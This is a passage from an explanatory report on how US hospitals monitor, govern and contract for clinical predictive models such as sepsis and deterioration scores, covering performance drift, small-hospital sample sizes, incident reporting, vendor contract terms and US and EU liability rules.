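| Adverse outcomes after a CT or MR scan | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

All four got worse. In the later period, the deterioration model had a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers come from the same regression, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had a true risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk of about 13%.

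Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. This is clear for the deterioration and sepsis models but not for the imaging model, which lost 0.03 of AUROC in its first six months while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1. A hospital that tracked only calibration would have noticed that model's decline late, so hospitals need to track both calibration and ranking.

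Months with more missing inputs and longer delays tended to have worse calibration. In the deterioration and sepsis models, missing data increased most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. Measures of data quality and timing explained 21% to 28% of the variation in performance, compared with 5% to 7% for changes in the patients. The result held when Kopanitsa left out any one of the four models. Missing data and delays rose either before calibration worsened or at the same time, so they may give an early warning, but not reliably.

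Each model contributed at most 24 monthly observations, and any two measures that worsen steadily over two years will seem related. The main regression adjusts for time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Feedback from treatment could also explain the decline in calibration. The deterioration and sepsis models put patients on an escalation list or sent alerts, and their calibration slopes each fell by 0.30. The other two models didn't interrupt staff, and their slopes fell by 0.17 and 0.14. One would expect this pattern if staff prevented some of the events that the first two models predicted. But an effective alert should affect calibration soon after launch, and calibration kept getting worse after six months. Staff might have responded to more alerts over time, but deteriorating data seem a simpler explanation. The study had no comparison group whose scores were hidden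 from staff, so it can't show whether feedback contributed.

Models elsewhere have been more stable. The developers of the cancer model found that it performed consistently on live data. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. The discharge model at Virtua lost accuracy at launch but then remained stable for 16 months. Drift is common enough to look for, but there is no typical rate of decline that hospitals can assume.

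### Whether hospitals really monitor their models

In the 2024 AHA survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive models reported evaluating or monitoring at least a few of them after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch.

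Yesil's article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or what it counted as formal oversight. The article's evidence also doesn't establish its conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". A project may have had oversight that its paper left out, particularly if the researchers wrote it soon after launch, and an analyst can monitor a model without a formal role for clinicians. Even if the 12 projects were a random sample of deployments and their papers were complete, up to about a quarter of all deployments could have formal oversight.

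Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, has warned that no American health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. He gave the warning in a 2025 report from a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, and *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) recounts it. Handler's article cites no survey to support his judgement.

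Califf's claim is too strong if taken literally. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured the accuracy of Epic's updated sepsis model at four health systems while it was sending alerts, and Gallo and colleagues estimated whether Stanford's deterioration alerts helped patients. But each was a research project on a single model, and the sepsis alerts may have affected the measured accuracy. If validating means showing that every model in routine use is still accurate and still helps patients, Califf may well be right.

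The survey question requires much less, since a single check after launch counts. A physician-scientist interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* called current practice "pretty elementary", saying that staff put a tool into use, look at its performance "at some time point down the road" and see whether it matches the published results. IHI writes that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. AMIA's conference panel *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care* starts from the view that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring.

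The 79% and Califf's claim can therefore both be roughly true. To check, researchers could draw 50 hospitals at random from those that reported monitoring, and choose one model at each so that the hospital can't pick its best. They would ask for the latest monitoring report and check its date, the number of patients and the result that would have led to action. They would also ask how the hospital separates a loss of accuracy from the effect of treatment. If most hospitals had a report but few could answer the last question, the survey and Califf would both be right. If many had no report, the survey answers would be too optimistic.

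### Who can update or retire a model

A hospital that finds a problem can move the threshold, recalibrate the model, retrain it or stop using it. Recalibrating changes the predicted risks but not the order in which the model ranks patients. The simplest form involves estimating two new numbers. Retraining re-estimates the whole formula on newer data. The table shows who can usually make each change, though a contract or local policy may differ.

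| Change | Vendor model | Home-built model |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Usually the hospital | The hospital |
| Recalibrate | The vendor, unless its software lets the hospital adjust the scores | The modelling team, with the committee's approval |
| Retrain | The vendor, or the hospital if the vendor offers local training | The modelling team, which then repeats the local checks |
| Retire | The hospital can stop using it, and the vendor can withdraw it | The committee and the IT staff who run it |

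If a model only sends alerts, a hospital can move the alert threshold instead of recalibrating the model, which helps when the vendor won't recalibrate it. In the later months of Kopanitsa's deterioration model, a predicted risk of 48% corresponded to a true risk of about 40%. A hospital that wanted alerts at a true risk of 40% could have set the threshold at 48% and flagged the same patients as a recalibrated model. But moving the threshold doesn't correct the percentage itself, so doctors who see it will still read 48% for a patient whose risk is about 40%.

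Neither remedy improves the ranking. Kopanitsa's imaging model, whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, would have needed repaired inputs or a new formula. Retraining takes many more cases than recalibration, and a small hospital may not have enough.

Before any of these changes, somebody should check the data feed. If lactate results have stopped arriving and the hospital retrains the model without noticing, the new model will not use lactate. The patients still lose a useful warning sign, and the hospital has approved a new model when it only needed to correct a laboratory code. Recalibration can hide a broken feed in the same way.

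Retiring a model is harder because most models keep running unless someone decides to stop them. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes "sunset" clauses for systems whose performance nobody can monitor. The licence would expire after a short period, and the system would then have to pass validation again. A hospital could apply the same rule to its own approvals, including those for vendor models, so that it stops using a model unless someone shows that it still works.

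This would have forced the organisations that kept the first Epic sepsis model to make a decision. It would also create a lot of work. With one-year approvals, Duke would have had to revalidate one of its 52 models each week. A hospital could limit the rule to models it can't monitor in any other way, as the 2021 proposal does.

Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, said at a 2026 webinar that part of the challenge with AI is to find the unsuccessful uses quickly and end them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). The 2021 framework calls for a plan to remove a system that starts to fail. Removing a model safely takes planning because staff may have given up older habits when it arrived. If nurses stopped calculating the National Early Warning Score because the software was monitoring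 their patients, the hospital has to get them doing it again before it switches the alerts off.

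## Small, rural and independent hospitals

The procedures at Duke, Stanford and Advocate Health depend on data scientists, engineers and committees. An independent hospital with 40 beds may have one analyst or none. In the 2024 AHA survey, small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive models, and those that used them were less likely to check them.

### Which hospitals use and check models

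The table shows Chang and colleagues' findings for 2024. The last three columns are shares of the hospitals that use models, and appear to count those that checked all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

| Type of hospital | Uses models | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Checked after going live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
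| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customer of the leading EHR vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another EHR vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

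Model evaluation became more common nationally between 2023 and 2024 but changed little at independent hospitals. The share of system hospitals that checked their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, and the share that checked for bias rose from 46% to 62%. Among independent hospitals, the share checking for accuracy went from 44% to 41%, and the share checking for bias from 30% to 31%. The changes at independent hospitals could be chance, since the 2024 sample had only about 170 of them with models, but the 35-point gap in accuracy checks between the two groups that year is too large to be chance.

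Some of that gap may arise because system hospitals can count tests done elsewhere in their system.

However, about 33% of all system hospitals used models but did not report checking most of them after launch, compared with about 23% of all independent hospitals. The share was higher among system hospitals because many more of them used models at all.

Rural hospitals are often also small and independent, so the table can't show which of these matters. Richwine and colleagues separated them statistically in the 2025 survey. Among hospitals that were otherwise alike, system members were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to use predictive models, and customers of Epic, the leading EHR vendor, were 21 points more likely than other vendors' customers. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 13 points more likely than the rest. Urban and rural hospitals differed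 by only 0.2 points. Remoteness may still matter, because critical access hospitals were still eight points less likely than other hospitals to use the models.

Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were also six percentage points less likely to use predictive models. According to a summary in the Health AI Partnership's *The Landscape of AI Implementation in US Hospitals*, a Stanford study of more than 3,500 US hospitals similarly found that use is concentrated in certain regions and that the areas with the greatest healthcare needs are less likely to benefit.

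### Why a small hospital needs years of data

Even a small hospital with a skilled analyst has a statistical problem. To estimate a model's sensitivity, the analyst needs patients who had the event, and the number needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 patients.

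Suppose a small hospital has 2,000 admissions a year and 3% of those patients deteriorate. The table compares it with the larger invented hospital and with Duke, which counted 1,370 unplanned intensive care transfers and 851 deaths when it tested a deterioration model on 2024 data. Some patients may be in both of Duke's counts, so the table gives its total as a range.

| Setting | Events a year | Time to collect 246 |
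|---|---|---|
| Duke, deterioration | 1,370 to 2,221 | 6 to 9 weeks |
| Invented hospital, 10,000 admissions, 5% deteriorate | 500 | 6 months |
| Small hospital, 2,000 admissions, 3% deteriorate | 60 | 4 years |
| Small hospital, only the fifth of patients who need an interpreter | 12 | 20 years |
| Small hospital's clinics, 20,000 appointments, 10% missed | 2,000 | 6 weeks |

A hospital of this size would need four years to measure how well a sepsis model works, which is too long to be useful. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and the redesigned one in 2022, so the hospital would have finished measuring the old model just as the new one came out. Comparing patient groups is practically impossible. But missed appointments are common enough for the same hospital to test a scheduling model properly within weeks.

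The hospital can also accept a wider margin of error. After one year and 60 events, an observed sensitivity of 80% has an interval from about 70% to 90%, which is precise enough to identify a very bad model. If a model flagged only five of the first 15 patients who deteriorated, the interval would run from 15% to 58%, so the hospital would know within three months that the true sensitivity was not 80%.

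A gradual decline is much harder to detect. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, a yearly test with a false-alarm rate of 4% would miss the change almost half the time.

PPV is easier to measure because the uncertainty of the estimate depends on the number of patients flagged. If the model flags 200 patients a year and 48 of them deteriorate, the PPV is 24%, with an interval from about 18% to 30%. Checking for missing inputs doesn't require any outcome data.

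These numbers can't explain the whole gap in the AHA survey, because it counts evaluations of any size. Small hospitals also trailed large ones by only nine percentage points in evaluating accuracy, while independent hospitals trailed system members by 35. Staff and money probably matter more than the number of patients, which fits the earlier finding that hospitals with high margins were more likely to test models locally.

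### Who could share the work

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who pays | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent system's central team | The team tests the model, and local staff plan the response to alerts | The health system | The team may have built or chosen the model |
| EHR vendor's testing tool | The hospital runs the vendor's software on its own records | The vendor pays for the software, the hospital for staff time | The vendor may also sell the model |
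| Outside assurance laboratory | The laboratory tests a product on several hospitals' records | Vendors, hospitals or government | A laboratory that vendors pay may hesitate to fail their products |
| Help network | Experienced organisations advise, and the hospital carries out the work | Mostly charities so far, with the hospital paying for the model | Advisers may have products or services to sell |
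| Public support centre | Government-funded staff advise many hospitals | Taxpayers | A centre that has to show results may promote models of little use |

Duke's central team is extending its deterioration model to smaller hospitals in its system, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report* (2026). The model went live at Duke University Hospital in May 2025 and at Duke Raleigh Hospital in January 2026. At Duke Regional Hospital, the team logged 119 notifications from January to March 2026 and is comparing them with emergency calls, intensive care transfers and deaths. The team will then set that hospital's thresholds based on how the model performs there and how many patients the nurses have time to see.

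This gives a smaller hospital a local check that it might not be able to run on its own. Duke is only now studying the model's effect on deterioration, so it is not yet known whether patients benefit.

A central team, which independent hospitals lack, can also pool data across sites. Five hospitals with 60 events each a year would together reach 246 in about ten months. But one hospital's sensitivity could be 60% even when the pooled figure is 80%, so the team should still look at each site's results, however imprecise.

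In 2024 Epic released open-source software that helps hospitals validate AI models. It automates data collection and mapping, the most time-consuming part of validation, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). The software also lets a hospital compare results between groups of patients.

Duke and the University of Wisconsin worked with Epic to test the software on Epic's readmission model, which both had used since 2017. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation concludes that hospitals with few resources could use the software to validate models independently. Both test sites were large academic systems, so this has not yet been shown. Hospitals with another company's EHR would presumably have to map the data themselves, and these hospitals have lower evaluation rates.

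Anyone can inspect open-source code, which reduces the conflict of interest in using a vendor's tool to test the vendor's model. But the results still depend on the choice of outcome. If a hospital had tested the first Epic sepsis model against Epic's billing-code definition, it could have gotten a reassuring AUROC even if the software worked perfectly. A hospital with 60 events a year also has too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, whatever software it uses.

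Outside laboratories could combine records from dozens of small hospitals, whose patients may differ from those in a vendor's training data. But the work is slow. Duke's test of its sepsis model at Summa Health in Ohio took months of collaboration, data preparation and workflow planning.

Much of the activity so far has been guidance rather than testing. Healthcare Dive reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit, and the National Association of Community Health Centers announced a partnership on standards, education and research to validate tools in low-resource settings. The Minnesota Department of Health includes the coalition's 2026 governance playbooks in a list of resources and describes them as suitable for organisations of all sizes. A playbook can help a hospital set up a committee, but the hospital would still have to test a sepsis model to find out whether it works there.

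### What a year of outside help achieved

The best-documented support network is the Health AI Partnership's Practice Network, which Duke coordinated from September 2024 to September 2025. It helped five organisations that were each adopting their first AI tool. Ten other organisations advised them, including health systems, a law firm and an EHR vendor. Only one of the five was a hospital, and the others were federally funded community clinics. Their tools included a sepsis model and a model that predicts missed appointments, but also software that writes clinical notes.

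By the end, three of the five teams had piloted their tools and the other two were preparing to. In a survey, 89% of respondents, presumably individual staff rather than teams, rated their knowledge of AI as medium or high. The published results don't include any tool's accuracy or its effect on patients.

The participants had struggled to interpret vendors' data and to judge how tools performed in practice. Most had no process for governing AI, and all found the cost a major barrier, even with free advice.

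Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* follows one participant, North Country HealthCare, which runs 13 clinics in northern Arizona. The clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily. North Country's EHR vendor was ending support for the version it used, and its chief information officer and compliance director had both left. The clinics were trying to adopt note-writing software, but an unreliable connection would be even more disruptive for a model that needs fresh data every 15 minutes.

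Charities paid for the programme. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) call for public money to expand it, noting that the US has about 6,200 hospitals and 1,500 community health centres. Their co-authors include staff of Epic and of law firms that could gain from wider adoption. Mark Sendak, who co-led the partnership, now runs Vega Health, which plans to bring tools from Duke and elsewhere to community and rural hospitals. There is no evidence that these interests distorted the advice, but a hospital should know about them when an adviser recommends a product.

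Public support has a precedent in the regional centres that the federal government funded from 2010, which helped small and rural practices choose and install EHRs. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of an EHR, compared with 58% of non-participants. The centres may account for only part of the difference, since practices that sought help were probably already keener to adopt an EHR.

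Gulamali and colleagues want similar centres for AI and say funders should judge them by safe and effective use rather than adoption. Installed models are easy to count, but a centre judged that way would get no credit for advising a hospital not to buy a poor one. As of 2026, the plans were at an early stage. Duke was exploring options with North Carolina's Office of Rural Health, and Richwine and colleagues mention the federal Rural Health Transformation Program only as a possible source of support.

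### Whether to use a model without being able to monitor it

The argument for going without a deterioration model is that a hospital may give up little benefit. It can still use the National Early Warning Score, which ranked patients slightly better than the Epic index at Yale. A hospital without the staff for bedside meetings like Stanford's might also get the model's false alarms without its benefit. With two nurses on a night shift, each false alarm takes up half the staff.

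An early warning may be more useful in a remote hospital, because doctors have to decide on a transfer sooner if the nearest intensive care unit is an hour away. Models may also perform better in small hospitals, since the first Epic sepsis model did better at hospitals with fewer very sick patients.

Gulamali and colleagues also argue that it would be unfair for regulators to require local validation before they fund the capacity to do it, because hospitals with few resources would be unable to use AI at all and the gap between rich and poor hospitals would widen. Accreditation could have the same effect if it brought further costs. This argument is persuasive only if the models help. If they don't, a rule that keeps untested models out of poor hospitals protects patients.

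Much depends on what happens when the model fails unnoticed. Suppose that a working model gets earlier treatment to 12 of the small hospital's 60 deteriorating patients each year. If nurses stop calculating their own scores, a year of unnoticed failure might delay treatment for 12 patients who would have received it in time before the model arrived. The model then does more good than harm only if it works more than half the time. If the nurses keep scoring by hand, a year of failure might delay treatment for only two patients, and the model would come out ahead if it worked more than one-seventh of the time. (This ignores the cost of false alerts.)

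A hospital that can't measure sensitivity precisely could still reasonably use a model if independent researchers have tested it at similar hospitals, nurses check patients independently of it, and someone would quickly notice if it failed. Without these safeguards, using the early warning score alone is safer.

A model failure is hard to notice in a small hospital because alerts are rare. If a model produces 200 alerts a year, more than half of all days will pass without one, and a whole week without an alert will happen by chance about once a year. Someone therefore has to check when the model last ran and whether its inputs arrived, rather than rely on a gap in alerts to reveal a failure. The EHR vendor could send both facts to the nurse in charge every morning, so the check wouldn't require a data scientist.

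## Incident reports, contracts and liability

Suppose the invented hospital's laboratory changes its code for lactate, and the deterioration model runs without lactate results for a month. During that month, a woman with a kidney infection has a high lactate result that never reaches the model, so she scores below the alert threshold and her nurse gets no alert. By the time anyone notices how ill she is, she needs intensive care, and she dies two days later.

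About 42 patients deteriorate at this hospital each month, and the model normally misses 21 of them. If the fault lowers its sensitivity from 50% to 30%, it misses 29. The fault therefore causes about eight of these misses, but someone who read all 29 charts without a log of the model's inputs could not tell which eight.

### Who might answer for a missed alert

| Who | What they may have to explain | Vendor model or home-built model |
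|---|---|---|
| Nurse and doctor | Why they didn't notice her decline without an alert | The same for both |
| Department | Whether it told staff how many patients the model misses | The figures may come from the vendor or from colleagues |
| Governance committee | Why it approved a model without a daily check for missing inputs | It may need the vendor's evidence to review a vendor model |
| IT staff | Why nobody connected the laboratory's change with the model | The vendor may hold some of the logs, while a home-built model has only the logs its team kept |
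| Developer | How the formula treats a missing lactate, and why the program raised no alarm | A vendor is a separate company with a contract, while a home-built model's developers usually work for the hospital |

The nurse and doctor are the easiest to question because their names are in the patient's record, while the person who approved the model a year earlier is much harder to find.

A hospital that built its own model can investigate every step itself, but it has no outside company to share the cost. If a vendor supplied the model, the two may blame each other. The vendor can fairly point out that the hospital's own laboratory changed the code, and the hospital can fairly reply that the software should have raised an alarm when an input disappeared.

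In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, describes a harder, hypothetical case in which nothing malfunctions. A hospital has a tool that checks 60 items in each record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. The tool replaced a simpler, less accurate check at the start of each shift. A patient recovering from surgery has unusual vital signs for reasons other than sepsis, so the tool sends no alert when he develops it, and he dies.

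Mello asks whether the nurse should have watched the patient more closely, whether the hospital should have kept the old check, and what the hospital told nurses about the tool's performance. If managers let nurses drop the old check without telling them how many cases the new tool misses, the managers bear much of the responsibility.

### Why nobody reports it

Hospitals learn about many safety problems from incident reports, which staff file when something goes wrong. Joyce and colleagues explain why these reports work poorly for AI tools. Patients and relatives often notice harm first, but they usually can't see that a model is involved. Staff may not know either, or may attribute the harm to something else. Software updates can also change a tool's risks without its users noticing.

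A missed alert is harder to report than a false one. A nurse who gets three false alarms in a shift knows what to complain about, but the nurse of the woman with the kidney infection has seen only a patient get worse, as 500 patients a year do at that hospital. If she files a report, she will probably describe a delay in treatment, which gives nobody a reason to look at the model. A hospital that relies on reports will therefore hear far more about false alarms than about patients the model missed.

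Staff under-report other kinds of harm too. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among the ten main patient safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. ECRI, an American non-profit, attributes under-reporting to complicated reporting systems and to staff not feeling safe raising concerns, according to TechTarget (2026). A nurse who thinks managers will blame her for missing a patient's decline has little reason to report it.

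### Flags, reviewers and a national network

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical owner and model owner. The reviewer records how serious the event was, its cause and what should change, and the two owners make the changes. Complaints that don't involve safety, such as those about an awkward workflow, go into a separate database. Dashboards then show which tools and locations have the most problems.

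Joyce and colleagues present this as an example for other health systems. They also suggest a "thumbs down" button for flagging outputs that look wrong, and a plan for how to pause each tool and what staff will do without it. Their advice to keep the deployment and governance teams separate also matters here, because people who chose a tool may be reluctant to find that it contributed to a death.

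They do not say how many events Duke's flag has caught, and one of them, Nicoleta Economou, works for the Duke programme that runs the process. The flag also only works if someone suspects that a tool was involved, so it would probably not have helped in the case of the missing lactate.

A hospital could get around this by having an analyst list, each week, the patients who deteriorated without an alert and look up the inputs behind their scores. The invented hospital would have about five such patients in a normal week, few enough for one person to review. After a week or two of the fault, the analyst would see that none of them had a recent lactate result. This method doesn't need incident reports, but it requires a log of the inputs.

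ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it extended the network to errors and near misses involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the person who sent it, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a hazard. ECRI says no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

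In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and covers tools such as note-writing software, whose mistakes people can read on the screen. The 35% who were unsure may be the most relevant result for predictive models, because even people whose job is safety often couldn't say whether they had seen an error.

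The network will probably be more useful for vendor models. If ten hospitals each report one strange miss by the same product, ECRI can compare the reports and look for a common cause.

### What nurses can override

A nurse can dismiss a false alarm fairly easily, but when the model fails to raise an alert, she has to call a doctor to see a patient whose score looks fine. This only works if she knows that the model misses many patients and the doctor is willing to come despite the score. A hospital can help by letting nurses call the emergency team whenever they are concerned about a patient, whatever the score.

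Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, and they call AI "a marketing term". For the claim about responsibility, they cite a magazine article and a nurses' union's press release about its own survey.

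One report opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override her hospital's AI scheduling system and finds nobody. The story can't show how common the problem is, and the system assigns shifts rather than scoring patients. But a nurse who wants to stop a faulty deterioration alert at night could have the same difficulty.

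Mello recommends that staff document why they accepted or rejected a tool's recommendation. This could protect a nurse who overrides an alert for a good reason, though it adds paperwork to every false alarm. It doesn't help a nurse who received no alert, because she has no recommendation to document a response to.

### What the contract lets a hospital do

After the woman's death, the hospital would want the vendor's logs, a list of recent changes to the model and perhaps an independent inspection. Whether it can get them depends largely on a contract it may have signed years earlier. A lawyer who advises hospitals, quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, says that when a tool fails, the records that could show why, such as its logs and performance figures, are often in the developer's hands. Medical Economics (2026) reports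 that many medical practices sign AI contracts without clear answers about what happens if a recommendation contributes to an error.

There appears to be no systematic study of hospitals' AI contracts. One likely reason is secrecy, since Epic's terms make the contract itself confidential. But the Washington State Department of Enterprise Services has published *Statewide Contract No. 23023 Electronic Health Records Solution* (2024), a contract for Epic's software that the state's public bodies can use. It covers the EHR as a whole, and a hospital may agree on different terms for a particular model.

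The table compares it with the terms that two publications recommend for AI tools. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on the governance of clinical AI, recommends the terms on testing, audits, versions and pausing. Mello and Guha (2024) recommend those on liability and insurance in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*.

| Issue | Recommended term | Epic's terms in Washington |
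|---|---|---|
| Testing | The vendor shares its test results, including results for patient groups | The hospital does all final testing and must satisfy itself that the software is accurate |
| Audits | Independent reviewers can audit the tool | The audit clause covers hourly charges and expenses |
| New versions | The vendor gives notice of important changes, and the hospital can return to an old version where feasible | The hospital has 18 months to adopt a new release before Epic can raise its fees or end support |
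| Pausing | The hospital can pause or disable the tool | The hospital must limit harm from errors, which may include turning functions off |
| Patients' claims | The developer pays for errors in the output, and the hospital for poor deployment or misuse | The hospital pays in nearly all cases |
| Vendor's liability | The contract sets a minimum level of insurance | Epic insures itself, but generally owes the hospital no more than its last 18 months of fees |

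The clause on patients' claims is the most one-sided. If a patient sues over care, the hospital must defend and compensate Epic, even where Epic was negligent. The exception applies only if Epic's negligence over a program error was the sole cause and the hospital's staff had met all nine of their listed duties, which include training, testing and confirming that information is accurate. It would almost certainly not apply in the lactate case, because the hospital's own laboratory changed the code and nobody noticed for a month. The clause applies only as far as the law allows, and some public hospitals may not be able to make this promise.

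Suppose the hospital pays Epic $4 million a year. If the family won $8 million from the hospital, the hospital could recover at most $6 million from Epic. That limit applies to the total of all the hospital's claims under the contract. The contract also excludes indirect losses. But it doesn't limit what the hospital might owe Epic under the clause on patients' claims.

One of the nine duties is to confirm the accuracy of information as if it were on paper. A doctor can check a recorded allergy by asking the patient, but nobody can check an alert that never appeared.

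As a federal rule requires, the contract lets hospitals share certain information about Epic's certified software, including problems with it, provided they reveal as little confidential information as possible. If another company's model connects to Epic's software, the hospital is responsible for making the two work together, and it may find that neither company accepts responsibility if the connection breaks.

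Philips' *General Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2026) include a schedule for software that monitors patients and calculates early warning scores. They define an error as reproducible behaviour that differs from the product's documentation and obstructs its use. Under that definition, a model with a documented sensitivity of 50% could miss half of deteriorating patients without this counting as an error. The monitoring software is under warranty for 90 days from going live, which is too short to cover a gradual decline like the one Kopanitsa measured. The subscription lasts at least five years, so a hospital that loses confidence in the software may have to keep paying for it. Philips can also audit how the customer uses the software.

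Mello and Guha argue that hospitals should bargain for better terms because they are in a "buyer's market", with many AI developers competing for contracts and access to patient data. Hospitals may have that advantage with a start-up looking for its first customers, but the Washington contract suggests that they have less of it with the leading EHR vendor. The state government held a competitive tender and still ended up with these terms. An ordinary hospital has even less bargaining power, because it can't realistically replace its whole record system over one sepsis model.

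### What an American court would ask

To win compensation, the woman's family would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care and fell below the expected standard, and that this caused her death. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare. None of the cases they describe is about a model that failed to flag a deteriorating patient. Their review dates from early 2024, so there may be relevant later rulings.

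The closest case is *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, which alleged that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence, which the patient had probably never seen, left the final decision to the doctors. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes such contracts as a useful defence, so hospitals can expect to see more of them.

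Other courts have been less favourable to developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a defective screen design had misled doctors into thinking they had scheduled an order when they hadn't. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients said that a hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. The court let them sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice, because the software handled administrative functions. A lost laboratory feed looks more like poor maintenance than a wrong diagnosis, so the woman's family might also sue for ordinary negligence.

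A product liability claim against the vendor would be difficult. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it isn't a tangible object, and most states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. The plaintiff also has to explain how and why the software made an error, not just show that it made one.

This makes a broken feed easier to sue over than a model that misses a patient. The family could use the input logs to show that the lactate was missing, and could point to a safer design that raises an alarm when an input disappears. The family of Mello's surgical patient would have to find a flaw in a formula that worked well for most people. The developer could also argue that the patient would have died under the older, less accurate check too.

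Both families would struggle to prove that the missing alert caused the death. In American courts, they would usually have to show that this was more likely than not. A defence lawyer would point out that Gallo and colleagues studied Stanford's deterioration alerts and found no clear difference in deaths.

The standard of care is becoming stricter, at least in written guidance. Courts traditionally judged care by what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would usually do. The 2024 edition of the Restatement of Torts, an influential legal guide, instead uses what similar providers regard as competent, and rejects the defence that many others give equally poor care. If courts apply this to hospitals, a hospital that never monitored its model could not excuse itself by showing that many other hospitals don't monitor theirs.

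If the hospital built the model itself, a patient's family has no separate manufacturer to sue, and a product liability claim against the hospital looks unlikely because it didn't sell the model to anyone. The family would probably claim negligence in building, testing or maintaining the model. The hospital would hold nearly all the evidence, including any emails in which its analysts warned about missing inputs.

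Mello notes that few negligent injuries of any kind lead to claims. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives hospitals little reason to monitor their models. It could even discourage them from keeping records, because records that help explain a death can also help prove negligence. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protections for organisations that share information about AI safety events.

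### The new European rules

The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, is much more favourable to patients. It applies to products that enter the market or come into use after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including cloud-based software, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

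The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so a clause like Epic's could still shift costs between the company and the hospital but could not reduce the family's compensation.

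A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect a deterioration model to catch every patient who deteriorates, so a missed patient would not automatically make the product defective. A program that keeps scoring patients without warning after losing an important input would be harder to defend.

The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A European hospital that builds its own model could therefore face a product liability claim as the manufacturer, although this may depend on whether a court considers the hospital's work a commercial activity.

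## What regulators and accreditors require

No single law governs hospitals' predictive models. Some American rules bind the companies that make the software, and others bind the hospitals that use it. The most detailed advice on monitoring is voluntary. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Status | Models it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
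| FDA device law | Makers of medical devices | For many devices, a review before sale | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 | Vendor models that count as devices, and in principle home-built ones |
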